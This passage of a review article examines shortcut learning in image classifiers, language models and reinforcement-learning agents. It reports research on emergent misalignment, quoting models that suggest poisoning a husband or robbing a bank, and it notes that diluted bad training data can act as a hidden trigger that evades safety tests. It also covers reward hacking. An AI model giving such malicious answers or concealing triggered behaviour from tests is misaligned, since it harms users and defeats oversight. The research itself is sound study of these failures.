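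The evidence that networks differ from people holds up better. When images were divided into 36 shuffled tiles, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the standard network kept 28%. The Stylized-ImageNet experiments also still show that training data can change which cue a network uses. Burgert and colleagues found further support for this by training the same architecture on other kinds of images. Networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and networks for medical images depended more on color, as one would expect if networks use whichever predictive cues their training data contain.

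The dispute is a bigger problem for the unifying hypothesis than for the claim that networks see differently from people. Researchers identified the easy feature as texture in 2018 and as local shape in 2025. Nobody had measured beforehand how available either feature was, so both findings could be counted as support for the hypothesis.

### Learning from mislabeled pictures

An adversarial example is a picture that has been altered to make a classifier fail but looks nearly identical to the original, so a new background or missing texture can't explain the error. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the alteration changes patterns that people can't perceive but that reliably predict the category. They call these patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to the picture can remove or reverse them.

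Their main experiment works as follows:

1. Take a trained network and a picture of, say, a dog.
2. Alter the picture slightly, so that the network answers "cat" while people still see a dog.
3. Label the altered picture "cat".
4. Train a new network on a whole collection of such pictures.
5. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The new network classified ordinary pictures well, even though its training set looks full of mistakes to a person. If it had learned from what people see in that set, it should have done badly on ordinary cats. The altered pictures must therefore have contained something that also distinguishes real cats.

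The researchers made two versions. In one, they chose the new label at random, so the visible dog did not help predict it. In the other, they gave all pictures from one category the same wrong label. Visible dogs then predicted "cat", and a network that learned this would misclassify ordinary dogs. Learning in the second version is therefore harder to explain without the imperceptible patterns. The researchers also built a dataset that kept mainly the robust features. Networks trained on it in the normal way gained some resistance to adversarial examples, according to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026).

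On this reading, an adversarial example is a case of shortcut learning. The fragile pattern predicts the category in training and in an i.i.d. test, but fails when someone changes it without changing the animal. Unlike hospital tokens, fragile patterns may predict the category in every ordinary photograph. They are unintended mainly because people don't use them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a mismatch between a human idea of robustness and the structure of the data.

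*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* accepts that some adversarial examples use non-robust features but points out that others may not. It calls the latter "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

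### Superposition

The other leading explanation concerns how a network stores features. Many researchers think a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its units' activities. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most pictures, the network can store many more than 500 by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

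Overlap causes interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading of feature j as

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

where aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and vᵢ is its direction. The product vⱼ · vᵢ is zero if two directions are at right angles and grows as they overlap.

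Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature "cat ear" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 other features. An ordinary picture contains five of them at full strength, which adds at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the cat-ear reading, and the network can learn to ignore an amount that small. But if someone changes the picture so that all 200 features rise by 0.1, they add 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1. That is the same reading a full-strength cat ear would produce, although the picture contains no ear and no single feature has changed much.

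Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, meaning that the networks stored more features in the same space. As superposition increased, the networks became easier to fool, except for a dip where features sat in opposite pairs. To test the reverse, they made the networks more robust through adversarial training, which means training on altered inputs with the correct answers, and superposition fell.

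Stevinson and colleagues used a small classification task in which every input was genuine evidence for one of the classes, so there was no fragile pattern to exploit. They could also calculate the true class after any alteration. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and their direction closely matched the direction calculated from the overlaps (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

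Their account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. When features in the training data occurred independently, each network arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were strongly correlated, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues' account can also explain this transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures could learn the same fragile patterns.

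### Evidence from larger networks

Nobody can list the features of a real image classifier, so the evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each version. This is a second network that reconstructs the first one's activity from a few entries in a long list of features. The reconstruction should be less accurate when features overlap more. It was more accurate for the more robust networks, which suggests that they had less superposition.

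Gorton and Lewis also counted active features. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, as expected if it worked by slightly changing many features at once. A simpler attack raised it only to 128, so attacks don't always cause a large increase. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to change superposition directly in a real network and so can't say how much of the vulnerability it causes, although they think it might be the main cause.

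Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer before the final output. When ten categories shared only two dimensions, the overlaps between categories predicted how an attack would affect categories other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, so interference between categories explains much less when the layer is wider. However, strong regularization, which penalizes large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and they present their explanation as a complement to older ones.

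### Joining and separating the explanations

The result with the mislabeled pictures has another possible explanation. Gorton and Lewis propose that an adversarial alteration contains faint combinations of features that are useful in their own right. A new network trained on the altered pictures could learn those features and then recognize ordinary cats.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the accounts by arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. To test this, Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 weak features to represent non-robust ones. After adversarial training, the networks had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, whereas after ordinary training they had dropped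 none at the two highest levels.

The experiment's design made this striking match likely. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the published settings imply that an attack could shift an input by roughly 1, so the networks gained little from keeping them. The networks also only had to reconstruct their inputs, so the features had no categories to predict. "Non-robust" therefore means weak in Elimadi's experiment, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use it to mean predictive but fragile. The chain is plausible, but testing it would require real classifiers.

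It also explains why some obvious experiments can't distinguish the two accounts. If fragile patterns in the training pictures are to blame, removing them should make a network more robust. The superposition account also predicts an improvement, because the network would have less to store. Two other experiments would be more informative.

| Experiment | Expected if fragile features are the cause | Expected if superposition is the cause |
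|---|---|---|
| Keep the pictures the same and force the network's features further apart | It stays easy to fool | It becomes much harder to fool |
| Keep the overlap the same and remove only the fragile patterns | It becomes much harder to fool | It stays easy to fool |

If a network became more robust while storing more features in the same space, that would count against superposition as the main cause of adversarial examples. Sorting adversarial examples into those that carry a fragile pattern and those that exploit one network's blind spots would help to measure how much each account explains. Nobody yet has the tools to do either test cleanly with photographs. Stevinson and colleagues have done something like the first in a small task, but their data contained no fragile patterns, so the result shows only that adversarial examples can occur without them.

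The answer matters for the unifying hypothesis because interference would be a different mechanism from the one behind the pneumonia network's failure, even though adversarial examples count as shortcut failures by the outcome definition either way. If interference is responsible, the network may have learned exactly the features its designers wanted but stored them too close together, without an easier feature displacing the intended one. Changing which features are predictive or available wouldn't remove the overlap unless it also changed how many features the network stores or how it arranges them.

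## Language models: surface cues and overly broad generalization

In two well-known failures of early language models, researchers could tell whether an easier feature had displaced the intended one, which they still can't do for adversarial examples. They identified the easy cue and built a test in which it was useless. Models that train on general text and then answer prompts are harder to judge, and one of their oddest failures, emergent misalignment, doesn't seem to depend on a surface cue.

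### Word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The two methods give different answers if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

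The training data, MNLI, mostly supported the word-matching rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that supported it and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule was right 89% of the time. About half of the exceptions had a negation in only the first sentence, and a model could handle those with another simple rule.

The HANS test consists of 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. In every pair, all the words in the second sentence also appear in the first, but the second follows from the first only half the time, so word overlap doesn't help predict the answer. Four models, including BERT, almost always answered "follows". They were nearly perfect when that was right but mostly scored below 10% when it was wrong, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test but 0% on HANS pairs that only swapped subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS hard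 but didn't show the same bias, scoring 75% when the second sentence followed and 77% when it didn't.

BERT's failure probably wasn't due to a lack of grammatical knowledge, since it did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS. But the improvement was uneven. When they left out passive sentences that implied their active form but kept passives that didn't imply the second sentence, BERT scored 0% on the omitted kind, probably because the extra data had replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

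### The word "not"

In the argument task mentioned in the first section, a model receives a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google". BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people.

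In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested BERT on choosing which of two statements connects a reason to a claim. When only one statement contained "not", choosing it was right 61% of the time overall but only 52% of the time in the test portion, so "not" alone can't explain BERT's score. Better evidence that BERT relied on surface cues is that it still reached 71% when it saw only the two statements, without the reason and claim they were meant to connect.

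Niven and Kao then added a copy of each example with the claim negated. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the other statement becomes the right one. A rule that uses only the statements gives the same answer both times, so it is right once per pair and scores 50%. On this mirrored test, BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%. They conclude that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for a model trained on only 1,210 unmirrored examples, but the result doesn't show that BERT couldn't have learned the task from better data.

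Both cues came partly from the way people wrote the datasets. Du, He and colleagues (2022) explain in their survey, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, that crowd workers asked to write a sentence that follows from another often just deleted some words, which creates overlap. They also report that reliance on such cues varied with pretraining. RoBERTa, which resembles BERT but trains on general text differently, outscored BERT by around 20% on HANS.

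### Several kinds of training

The models in these experiments first learned from general text (pretraining) and then trained on labeled examples of one task (fine-tuning). The labeled examples were the training distribution, and the dataset's designers had decided which answers were right. A modern chatbot has no single set of labels, so the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues still applies, but separately to each stage of training.

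| Stage | What shapes the answers | Natural i.i.d. test | Intended solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text | More text of the same sort | Predict the next word |
| Fine-tuning | Sample responses | New requests of the same sort | Respond as the developers want |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own attempts | New tasks with the same scoring | Do what the score is meant to measure |
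| Prompting | Instructions and examples in the prompt | Another question in the same format | The rule the user has in mind |

These intended solutions can conflict. A model that continues a web page full of medical myths with another myth predicts text well, but a user who wanted medical advice would call it a failure. The model learned what pretraining was supposed to teach, so it would be misleading to say that it learned a shortcut in pretraining. Pretraining data are also so broad that it is often hard to tell whether a test is OOD.

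### Cues inside the prompt

The examples in a prompt can act as a small training set. Suppose a user includes four solved multiple-choice questions to show the format, and the answer to each happens to be A. The examples fit both "solve the question" and "answer A". A model that answers A to the fifth question because of this pattern has taken a shortcut, although its weights haven't changed. Gradient starvation can't directly explain that choice, because processing a prompt involves no gradients. Whatever makes the model favor one rule over the other must already be in its weights.

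A hint can have a similar effect without any examples. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) discusses prompts that include a remark such as "A famous professor thinks the solution is option C". Earlier experiments found that models tended to follow the remark whether or not it was right, then wrote a justification that didn't reflect how they had reached the answer. Following an expert is often sensible, so it is debatable whether this is a shortcut. The paper's own experiment is a clearer case. It trained models on artificial arithmetic problems in which certain numbers were directly correlated with the solution, and the models skipped reasoning steps more when those numbers appeared.

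*Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for text that was unrelated to a task but still changed models' answers. Some of this text improved accuracy, and some made models repeatedly choose the first option or return a prime number. These prompts look more like adversarial examples than learned shortcuts, because the search selected them for their effect on the answers, and they need not have appeared with those answers in the training data.

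A cue deliberately added during training makes a better test. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models that could call a search tool or run Python code. When factual training questions carried a tag that suggested web search, the models later made far more unnecessary searches on math problems with the same tag. The search measure rose by 19.9 points on one set of problems and 39.2 on another. When math problems in training carried tags that suggested code, those tags had little effect on factual questions, with changes in Python use ranging from −0.3 to +3.8 points.

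The training data had the same imbalance in both conditions, so the cue's predictivity doesn't explain the difference. Its availability might, but it is hard to see why a tag about searching would be easier to read than a tag about code.

### How well newer models cope

School-level math problems are a simple test for surface cues because researchers can change the wording without changing the answer. In 2024, researchers reported that reordering the statements in a problem reduced accuracy by over 30%, and that adding a single clause reduced it by up to 65%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) ran similar tests on the 100 problems used for the second result. When the prompt contained distracting information, accuracy collapsed only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models handled most changes in wording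 and format.

The large drops therefore apply to particular older models, not to language models in general. The comparison is loose because the newer study also used different prompts. That study includes o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, but much stronger models now exist. It gives no grounds for calling this a weakness of the best models in late 2026.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. Without distractors, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy on two benchmarks and lower accuracy on two others. With distractors, it was associated with lower accuracy on every benchmark and in every model tested. The extra reasoning may have caused the errors, but a model may also write more because it has already made a mistake.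 Sorting finished answers by length can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) also found cases where longer reasoning hurt, but the researchers had to build new tasks to find them. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Like other hand-picked tests, the new tasks can't show how common the weakness is.

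Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, and a grader might favor an answer because it is longer or comes first. The effect of position is easy to isolate, because swapping two answers shouldn't change which one is better, but length is harder because a longer answer may contain more information. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested how superficial cues affect models that grade factual explanations and creative writing. It found clear differences between models, so a bias in one grader is weak evidence about other graders.

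### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each followed by code with an unlabeled security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), when the team wrote that they were fed up with a husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behavior that conflicts with human values and goals.

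The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The model apparently learned something from whether the flaw was shown for teaching or secretly put into someone's software.

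Turner and colleagues at Imperial College London got a stronger effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. Quanta Magazine reports that their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect with incorrect advice in eight domains, including law and science. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank". Reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers had a similar effect, although a reward contains far less information than a written answer. The OpenAI researchers take this as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

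Training answers don't have to be harmful to cause misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong solutions to math problems. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with mildly wrong solutions to over 60% with the most absurd ones. They also taught the model false versions of 12 news facts, using one dataset produced by instructions to assert the falsehood and another that described a coherent world in which it was true. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers suggest that misalignment comes from training a model to state claims that it still represents internally as false.

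That explanation fits their data well, but Wang and colleagues had earlier found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The studies may not conflict, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the OpenAI grader classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

Differences in grading are a problem for the whole field. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behavior in eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of bad behavior could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. Reports that models recover quickly after a little good training mostly did not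 hold up once the researchers controlled for response length.

### Is the broad rule easier to learn?

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn a narrow rule, to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave as before, or a broad rule that also changes its behavior outside medicine. Both rules fit the training data. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn the broad rule because it is easier for the training procedure to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence for this as measures of efficiency, roughly how much a change to the weights reduces the training loss, and stability, roughly how well the result survives small disturbances.

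Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training a model on risky financial advice with several schedules for varying the size of the training steps over time. No schedule made the model behave much better on other topics at a similar or lower training loss. This mildly supports Soligo and colleagues, but changing the schedule is a rather weak way to search for a different solution.

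Misalignment may be easy to induce because a pretrained model already contains something like a bad character. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal features before and after training on bad advice. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in other models to web text about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training also weakened some other features, and that restoring them could realign the model too.

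Nadaf tested the same idea in a model with 14 billion parameters. Before training the model on bad advice, Nadaf identified a few internal directions that separated reckless speakers from careful ones. Blocking these directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the identified directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the narrow domain. It may have removed the ability to play any bad character, so the experiment doesn't establish that the broad rule is separate from the narrow one.

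Nadaf also tested whether these directions were "easy" in the sense that training could move along them with little change in the model's loss. Nadaf found no such flat direction, and the loss was about seven times more sharply curved along these directions than along matched random ones. The security-course control also did not work in this model, because training on it led to misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for plain insecure code.

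### How far the behavior spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a single broad rule. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, closer questions received more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation is between averages of up to 20 questions, so individual answers would be harder to predict. For three of the four datasets, closer questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a malicious answer. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where it wasn't strongly related to closeness in this way.

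Li, Dai and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. For example, they turned medical advice into code that returned the same advice, and insecure code into a conversation about programming. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Soligo and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models trained on different kinds of bad advice changed internally in nearly the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues found that training on medical and financial advice caused very similar internal changes (0.77, where 1 is identical), but they found no similarity between the changes caused by medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).

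Surface form therefore influences how far the bad behavior spreads, whereas in HANS the surface cue determined the answer. The results also suggest that "general misalignment" is too broad a term. Betley's model answered about 94% of the larger set of questions without clear misalignment, which wouldn't happen if it had learned to behave badly everywhere.

### An easy rule without a surface cue

Emergent misalignment can count as shortcut learning under the outcome definition. Suppose researchers intend a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but it learns to give bad advice on any topic. The model passes an i.i.d. test on new medical questions but fails on questions about boredom or money, where a model that had learned the intended rule would succeed. If a company instead trains a chatbot without noticing errors in its medical data, the failure doesn't count as shortcut learning.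 The company wanted good advice, so the chatbot already does the wrong thing on the training questions, much as Amazon's hiring tool did.

Reliance on a surface cue doesn't explain this failure, however. A cow classifier goes wrong by relying on grass, whereas the medical model would have behaved better if it had relied on a surface cue, the topic of the question. Although topic is easy for a language model to detect, and a simple preference for available features might therefore seem to favor the narrow rule, every training question was about medicine. Topic therefore couldn't help predict the answers, and the loss didn't reward the model for making its behavior depend on it.

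One way to test this is to add good answers on other topics to the training data. The topic then becomes informative, and the model should start to use it. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in 2026 suggest that it does. In the summary by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, diluting the bad data with other data hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the bad training examples, so the context had become a trigger. This is much closer to the familiar kind of shortcut, and more dangerous in practice, because the model would pass the usual safety questions.

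Emergent misalignment thus supports the idea that models prefer easy solutions, provided that "easy" means easy to reach from a particular pretrained model. A bad character takes many words to describe, but adopting one may be a small change for a model that has already learned from thousands of stories about villains. The number of straight pieces in a decision boundary and the size of a feature in the input don't depend on what the model learned in pretraining, so nobody could have used these measures to predict that fine-tuning a model on bad car maintenance advice would lead it to recommend robbing a bank.

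## Reinforcement learning: wrong goals and reward hacking

A fine-tuned language model has sample answers to copy, but a reinforcement learning agent learns only from its reward. This allows two kinds of failure. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the agent learns to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward in training, and pursues it competently under new conditions. In reward hacking, the reward fails to capture what the designers wanted, and the agent earns a lot of it in a way they didn't want. In their 2020 preprint, Geirhos and colleagues put policies that fail outside their simulator and programs that exploit their reward under the same heading. Goal misgeneralization, a term that came later, fits the preprint's taxonomy well, but reward hacking mostly doesn't.

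### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agents became good at reaching the end, but when the researchers put the coin in random places, they generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

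"Run right" is a shortcut by the outcome definition because it works on new levels with the coin at the end (the i.i.d. test) but fails on levels where the coin is elsewhere. "Get the coin" would succeed on those levels.

The failure rate is hard to interpret because an agent that runs through a level will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, which could explain the difference of 3.6 points. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

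Langosco and colleagues scored their agents differently, so their rates aren't comparable with these. They also estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it less often than that. The coin may therefore have had some influence on the agents, though clearly not enough to make them reach it reliably.

Armstrong and one co-author work for a company, Aligned AI, and the paper tested a proprietary algorithm on this problem. The algorithm compared unlabeled images from the new levels with the training data and proposed two candidate goals, roughly "reach the end" and "reach the coin". A person picked the right one. After some further training toward that goal, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. This is one method in one game, but it shows that the original training lacked little information, since a single choice between two goals was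 enough to redirect the agent.

Varying the training levels is another way to supply the information. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it, and more variation helped further. In those levels, an agent that only ran right could miss the reward, so agents got more reward if their behavior depended on the coin.

### Which goal did the agents learn?

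Langosco and colleagues guessed that the agents had learned to run right, but "go to the wall" would fit the training levels equally well. To distinguish between these two goals, they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time.

The training method used two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest when the character was touching the wall but had not yet passed through it. Its average predictions on 950 images were also much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and having a coin in the image made no clear difference. So the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, although the actor had learned to go right.

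Two networks in the same agent, trained on the same experience, learned different substitutes for the coin. This makes it harder to rank features by how easy they are to learn.

In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. Spreading the cheese over a larger region during training helped, but the agents kept using location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It's debatable whether that is an error, since nothing in training indicated whether color or shape mattered. In later experiments, such preferences changed with the random seed.

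Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, either because its features are simpler or because the agent encounters it more often. The second reason applies only to agents and might explain how one behaved in a game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Sometimes it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

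The explanation is plausible, but the researchers saw which goals the agents had learned before inferring that those goals were easier. The circularity objection therefore applies here too, although the permeable wall let them test which substitute goal the actor was following.

### Telling a wrong goal from a loss of skill

An agent that gets stuck in new conditions has also failed to generalize, but it hasn't misgeneralized a goal. Langosco and colleagues separate these cases by asking whether the behavior looks purposeful. For a sequence of moves τ, they compute two probabilities. One is the chance of seeing τ from an agent that pursues some goal, averaged over the possible goals. The other is the chance of seeing τ from an arbitrary rule for choosing moves, averaged over the possible rules. Goal misgeneralization requires that

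p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

on average, and that the reward in the new environment is low.

A test on a small grid compared a policy that walked to the goal's old position with one that had memorized a route and got lost when its starting point moved. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was over 99.9% for the first policy and about 7% for the second. The calculation needs a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

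In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use a looser definition that doesn't require reinforcement learning. In the new setting, the system must behave in a way that fits some other goal, even though it is capable of achieving the intended one, meaning that a little tuning would make it do so. They found the same pattern in systems quite different from the CoinRun agent, and didn't repeat the CoinRun experiment itself.

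In one experiment, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it, navigating skillfully around obstacles and collecting repeated penalties, even though it could observe the penalties. Acting at random would usually have scored about zero, so the agent's skill at navigating and following made its score worse.

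In another example, which involved no reward, the researchers gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. All ten examples had unknowns, so they fitted the intended rule and the rule "ask at least one question first" equally well.

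An agent can also change the conditions itself, without anyone introducing a new test set. In a simple world where trees grow back faster when more are standing, an agent earned reward by chopping them down. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned to chop less. When the researchers set the lowest regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

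### Copying an expert

Many robots learn by imitation, copying an expert's recorded actions instead of maximizing a reward. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network learning from recordings can predict braking well from the light, without learning to look for pedestrians. When the network drives the car, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network may not brake for a pedestrian. Pim de Haan and colleagues named this problem causal confusion in 2019. Because of it, giving the network more information, such as a view of the dashboard, can make it a worse driver.

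*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in policies trained on large collections of robot recordings. Three such policies picked up a can of Coke when told to put a spoon on a towel. Both tasks were in the training data, but in recordings from different laboratories. The policies seemed to have matched the scene to one laboratory and performed a task recorded there.

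They tested this explanation with a real robot arm and π₀, a policy already trained on large robot datasets. In the new training data, one camera position always went with one instruction and a second position with another. When the robot received the second instruction from the first camera position, it often carried out the first instruction. They then added recordings of a third object, filmed from both positions.

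| Training data | Degree of shortcut behavior (0 to 1, judged by people) | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera position each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both positions | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial images of each task from the other position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With the third object added, the camera position still distinguished the first two tasks perfectly, but position alone no longer determined what to do, so the policy had to use the instruction for at least some of the data. The 2% of random levels in CoinRun had much the same effect.

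Xing and colleagues also derived how closely camera position and task go together when a dataset consists of two equal parts with nothing in common. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), the association is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety within the two parts, measured in bits. If each part has one task and one camera position, C is 0 and the association is 1. If each part has four equally common tasks and four equally common positions, each contributes 2 bits, so C is 8 and the association falls to 1/3. The formula assumes that tasks and positions vary independently within each part.

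Adding camera positions can hurt a policy if it strengthens the link between position and task. In a simulation, the researchers increased the number of positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position, and one policy's success on new combinations of position and task dropped to zero. More positions helped only when they weakened that link.

### Cues that attach to a learned action

In imitation learning, every recording contains the right action from the start, but in reinforcement learning an agent must try an action before it can be rewarded for it. This seems to affect which shortcuts can form. In *Spurious Tool Use*, tags about searching led the model to search needlessly, while tags about code had little effect. Over 30 training steps, the model's accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on math. The model had learned to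 get better results by searching but not by running code, so it may have had no successful habit of running code to associate with the code tags.

The researchers checked this by swapping the tags. Placing search-related tags on math problems in training did not clearly increase the use of Python. Placing code-related tags on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. A strong shortcut therefore required both a tool the model had learned to use and a cue that suited that tool. The need for a suitable cue looks like availability, but this kind of availability depends on what the model learned about words in pretraining.

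One cue was only an instruction to put the final answer between two markers, a format common in systems that search for information. The instruction increased needless searches, and the size of the increase depended on how often it had accompanied factual questions in training.

| Share of training examples with the cue that were factual questions | Increase in needless searches on hard math problems |
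|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

At 70% the cue still carried information about the type of question, so the sudden drop in reliance is surprising if reliance simply follows how predictive the cue is. The researchers suggest there is a threshold. But they trained one small model once per condition, so the exact location of the drop is uncertain.

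The reward in this experiment depended only on the final answer, so a needless search did not lower it if the model ignored the results. When the researchers added a penalty for unnecessary tool calls, the effect of the cue almost disappeared. The misleading cue and the incomplete reward both contributed to the failure, so it combines the two problems introduced at the start of this section.

### When the exceptions are rare

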